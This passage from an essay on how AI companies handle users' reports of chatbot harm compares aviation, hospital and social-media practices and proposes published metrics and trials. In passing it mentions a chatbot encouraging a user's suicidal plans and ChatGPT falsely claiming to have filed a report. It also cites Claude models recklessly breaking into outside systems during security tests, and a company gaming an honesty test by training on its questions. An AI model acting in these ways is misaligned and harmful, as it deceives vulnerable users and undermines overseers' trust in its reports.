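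A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic writes to NASA about something that went wrong. Analysts read the report and may phone the sender for details. They remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender, who keeps it as proof of having reported. When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. NASA also publishes a database and a monthly newsletter so one airline's pilots can learn from another's mistakes.

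The FAA rewards people for reporting. It won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been accidental, involved no crime or crash, and been the pilot's first in five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people trust it. There is much less evidence on how many accidents it has prevented. Flying is far safer than it was in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and there is no comparable country that made those improvements without the reports. The limited immunity and the independent host probably do most to encourage reporting, since each removes a reason for fear. The alerts then lead to reported hazards being fixed, such as those on a runway.

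Ordinary chatbot users don't need immunity the way pilots do, because they usually haven't broken a rule. Some have, though. A man whose AI companion encouraged his suicidal plans may have bypassed a safeguard first, and he may not report the harm if he expects a ban. A company could promise not to punish people for minor violations they disclose in a report of harm. A similar promise might help its own employees even more, such as a support worker who closed a serious report by mistake.

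AI companies have no equivalent of the NASA team that handles aviation safety reports. Longpre and colleagues' form can send a report to several companies at once, but there are no independent analysts to read it, phone the sender and warn the whole industry. Such analysts could spot a fault that affects several companies' models, which no single company's support desk can do.

However, an outside body like this wouldn't get Martin an answer. NASA protects pilots by not keeping a record of who they are, and a pilot mostly wants to pass on a warning, but Martin wants to know what happened in his own conversations. An outside body would therefore have to work alongside the company's own process.

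### Better forms and human help

Proposals for better ways to report harm online rest on weaker evidence, mostly interviews and expert advice about social media. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, written with the technology non-profit Meedan, draws on interviews with nearly two dozen writers, journalists, technologists and other experts, and on an analysis of how reporting worked at five large platforms.

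Its main proposal is a page where people can follow their reports. The page would show each report's status and outcome, how long reviews usually take, and whether a person or software made the decision. People could also use the page to appeal. Of the five platforms, YouTube came closest to this, but PEN America found that YouTube's page for copyright complaints was better than its page for abuse reports.

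PEN America also wants platforms to let people save evidence even after a post is removed, add context, and get help from friends. The tracking page would hide abusive material unless the person clicked to see it. This feature would cost little to build and would suit Martin, who could check on his case without having to see the conversations about the neighbours again.

Qiwei and colleagues' participants asked for several of the same things. One wanted Discord to consider a whole private conversation instead of selected messages, which is almost exactly what a person harmed over months of chat needs. Another wanted an expert to take over because she was tired. One had asked 10 or 15 friends to report an impersonator and reported the account herself every day until it came down, which nobody should have to do to get a reply.

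Qiwei and colleagues suggest letting people tell the full story first, then having the system work out which rules apply. This would deal with reports that fit several categories. The classmate's fake, for example, might be a sexual image, an impersonation and part of a bullying campaign. They also suggest a single form for many websites, like the one American students use to apply to universities. Participants wanted people to reassure them and help with decisions, and software to handle chores such as finding the right form.

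One study participant sent screenshots to the teenage volunteer who moderated her Discord server, and within a few hours he removed the man who was threatening her. Reddit, a large company, did less. The volunteer knew the community and had few cases, which a company can't easily copy, but he also had the power to act, which support staff often lack.

Software could help people write reports. In *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, Falduti and Radu (2025) describe a chatbot they built with an OpenAI model for victims of image-based sexual abuse. It asks short questions one at a time, such as where the person is and when they found the images, then drafts a report they can send to a platform and the police. It works in many languages and doesn't ask for the person's name.

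Three legal experts tried it and agreed or strongly agreed that it collected enough information, gave accurate instructions and produced a usable text. No victims took part. The published results record one expert as agreeing that the instructions were effective, but the accompanying text describes the same expert's rating as poor.

The sample report shows why a person should check the draft. It gives the location of the incident as "Unknown, assumed to involve the ex-partner", which isn't a location. It also includes a demand for legal proceedings, which a victim might not want. The chatbot tells the user to reach the German police on 112, the general emergency number, rather than 110, the police number. These are small mistakes, but someone in distress may not catch them. The pilot supports little more than trying the idea with victims.

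### Advice from Freyd and Adler

Freyd's ten principles of institutional courage are also mostly expert advice. They include apologising, publishing data, going beyond what the law requires, educating leaders and running anonymous surveys. There is little direct evidence. In Smidt and colleagues' survey, institutional courage was associated with greater job satisfaction but not with fewer symptoms of depression or anxiety.

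The anonymous survey may be the most useful principle for an AI company because it is the only one that would reach people who never reported anything. Each quarter, a company could ask a random sample of users whether the product had harmed them, whether they had told anyone, and what happened next. The survey would also give the first real estimate of how much harm goes unreported, to replace the invented rates used in the previous section.

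Adler's advice is more specific and comes from an AI case. After reading Allan Brooks's conversations and his emails to OpenAI, Adler recommends that companies staff their support teams appropriately. He sympathizes with OpenAI because many support staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis and the company receives an enormous number of questions. Both problems are reasons to have a small specialist team that ordinary staff could send any message about delusions, self-harm or a frightened relative. Even a crude keyword search could have sent Brooks's second email to such a team, because he used the phrase "psychological harm".

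Adler wants companies to test whether a product is honest about its own abilities, and also to make that honesty one of the principles that govern its behaviour. Nobody has run a trial of this, but it hardly needs one, since false claims like those Brooks received are plainly bad for someone who needs help.

### How the practices compare

The table compares the main practices with what AI companies do now and shows a grade for the best evidence behind each practice. The grades, from strongest to weakest, are "experiment", "before and after", "correlation" and "expert advice".

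| Practice | Best evidence | Where tested | Current practice at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise or promise a change | Experiment, with an imagined case | Students reading about a clinic | Rare in replies to individuals |
| Investigate, disclose, compensate | Before and after, with comparison hospitals | Hospitals | No standing programme known |
| Explain decisions | Correlation | Reddit | OpenAI "may notify" banned users of reasons |
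| Grade complaints by severity | Correlation | Hospitals | No published results |
| Send reports to an independent body | Long use, no comparison | Aviation | No equivalent |
| Let people track a case | Expert advice and interviews | Social media | Some OpenAI support cases have numbers |
| Help people draft a report | Three experts' ratings | Image-based abuse | OpenAI's support assistant asks for details |
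| Provide specialist human help | Expert advice | One ChatGPT case | At OpenAI, a person may join after the AI |
| Make chatbots truthful about reporting | Expert advice, after a documented failure | ChatGPT | Google warns users on a help page |

Only the last two practices come from AI products, and the evidence for both is largely Brooks's case. The practices with the best evidence come from fields far from AI. They also improve different things, since the clinic experiment measured feelings a few minutes later and the hospital studies measured lawsuits.

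AI companies have become more open about one kind of failure, misbehavior by their own models. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and explained how a faulty setup had connected them to the internet.

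No company seems to publish anything comparable about harm that users report. Anthropic publishes the number of bans and appeals, and OpenAI publishes the number of notices it receives in the EU. Neither says how many people reported psychological harm, how many of those reports a person read, or what changed as a result. The closest thing to an investigation of harm to users is OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, which followed a very public failure.

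Some of the difference between how companies handle break-ins and user reports is understandable. Break-ins are few, a company can often reconstruct them from its logs, and the owner of the affected system may go public anyway. User reports are numerous, private and harder to verify. But the agent incidents show that a company can describe its own product's misconduct in detail and stay in business. Publishing a few anonymised user cases would take the same skills.

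### Four objections

Companies will worry that an apology invites a lawsuit. The hospital studies are reassuring, and many American states restrict the use of a doctor's apology as evidence. But a surgeon's mistake usually hurts one patient, while a fault in a model can hurt thousands of people in the same way. If a company writes to Martin that its chatbot wrongly encouraged his delusion, everyone with a similar transcript could quote the letter. No hospital study tests that situation. A company could reasonably start by sharing its factual findings and describing the fix, and admit legal fault only after a committee like Michigan's has reviewed the case.

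Cost is a weaker objection to reading reports than to paying for harm. Reading 10,000 detailed reports a week would cost about $7 million a year on the earlier assumptions. If half of them were accurate and the company paid $75,000 to 9% of those people, as if they were patients in Massachusetts, it would spend nearly $1.8 billion a year, about 250 times as much. Most harm from chatbots is probably less serious than a surgical injury, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a company could copy the investigations and explanations long before it could agree to hospital-style compensation. Patients got no compensation in 91% of the Massachusetts events.

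False reports are the easiest objection to answer, because none of these programmes accepts a complaint without checking it. Michigan defends itself when its committee finds no error. A participant in Qiwei and colleagues' study proposed that people sign a formal statement that they appear in an image and didn't consent to it, and that the other side be able to reply. An AI company can also check a report against its logs.

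The most serious objection is that "courage" could become public relations. In Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, Adler warns that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Hospitals have had the same problem. The US government now asks them to declare whether they have a disclosure programme, and Benjamin and Gallagher warn that legal mandates can lead hospitals to comply on paper without changing much. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues know of no organisation that measures its programme comprehensively, and some hospitals fear that the numbers would attract lawyers.

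A warm apology without supporting data deserves some suspicion. The best protection is for a company to commit in advance to a fixed set of figures and publish them even when they look bad.

### What a company could publish, and how to test it

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues list dozens of possible measures for hospitals, but say that earlier efforts failed mainly because collecting the data was too much work. A short list is more likely to stay in use. The list below adapts some of their measures to AI companies and gives the most obvious way to cheat on each.

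| Quarterly figure | How a company could cheat |
|---|---|
| Reports of harm received, by type and severity | Hide the form |
| Share of reports a person read, and the median wait | Skim them |
| Share of reporters who got a finding with reasons, and the median wait | Send form letters |
| Share of reports confirmed, rejected or left unresolved | Define harm narrowly |
| Confirmed faults fixed, and the median time to fix them | Count trivial changes |
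| How often the model falsely claims to have filed a report, in tests | Train it on the test questions |
| Reporters' answers on whether reporting was hard, the response inadequate, or the company punitive | Survey only satisfied people |

Outside auditors could catch most of this by rereading a random sample of reports and running their own tests. A company that makes reporting easy will receive more reports, so journalists and regulators shouldn't treat a rise in the first figure as proof that the product has become more dangerous.

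These figures would show whether a company was responding, but not whether its responses helped. To test that, the company could randomly assign adults who reported psychological harm to get either its usual reply or a fuller one. Anyone who reported an emergency would be left out of the experiment and go straight to a specialist. For the fuller reply, a trained person would read the report, explain what they found, say whether anything would change, and give the reporter a page for tracking the case. If the company couldn't yet give everyone the fuller reply, the people who got the usual one would be treated no worse than under the current system.

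A week later and again after three months, independent researchers would ask both groups about their distress, their trust in the company and the items on the betrayal checklist. They would also count how many people reported again, cancelled or went to a regulator. They would need answers from about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference in distress of a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference half that size, which may be more realistic for a single letter, would require nearly 1,600 in each. If half the participants dropped out, the larger version would need about 6,300 reports, fewer than the 10,000 assumed to arrive each week.

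This experiment would measure added harm directly, which none of the surveys of students or employees could do. It wouldn't show whether reports make the model safer, because a fix reaches people in both groups. A second experiment could test that by randomising faults instead of people. Staff would sort reports by fault, then send a random half of the faults to the model team with full transcripts and a deadline for a decision, and leave the rest to the usual process. Three months later, reviewers who didn't know which faults had received special treatment would search a fresh sample of conversations for all of them. Any fault dangerous enough to need fixing at once would have to be excluded.
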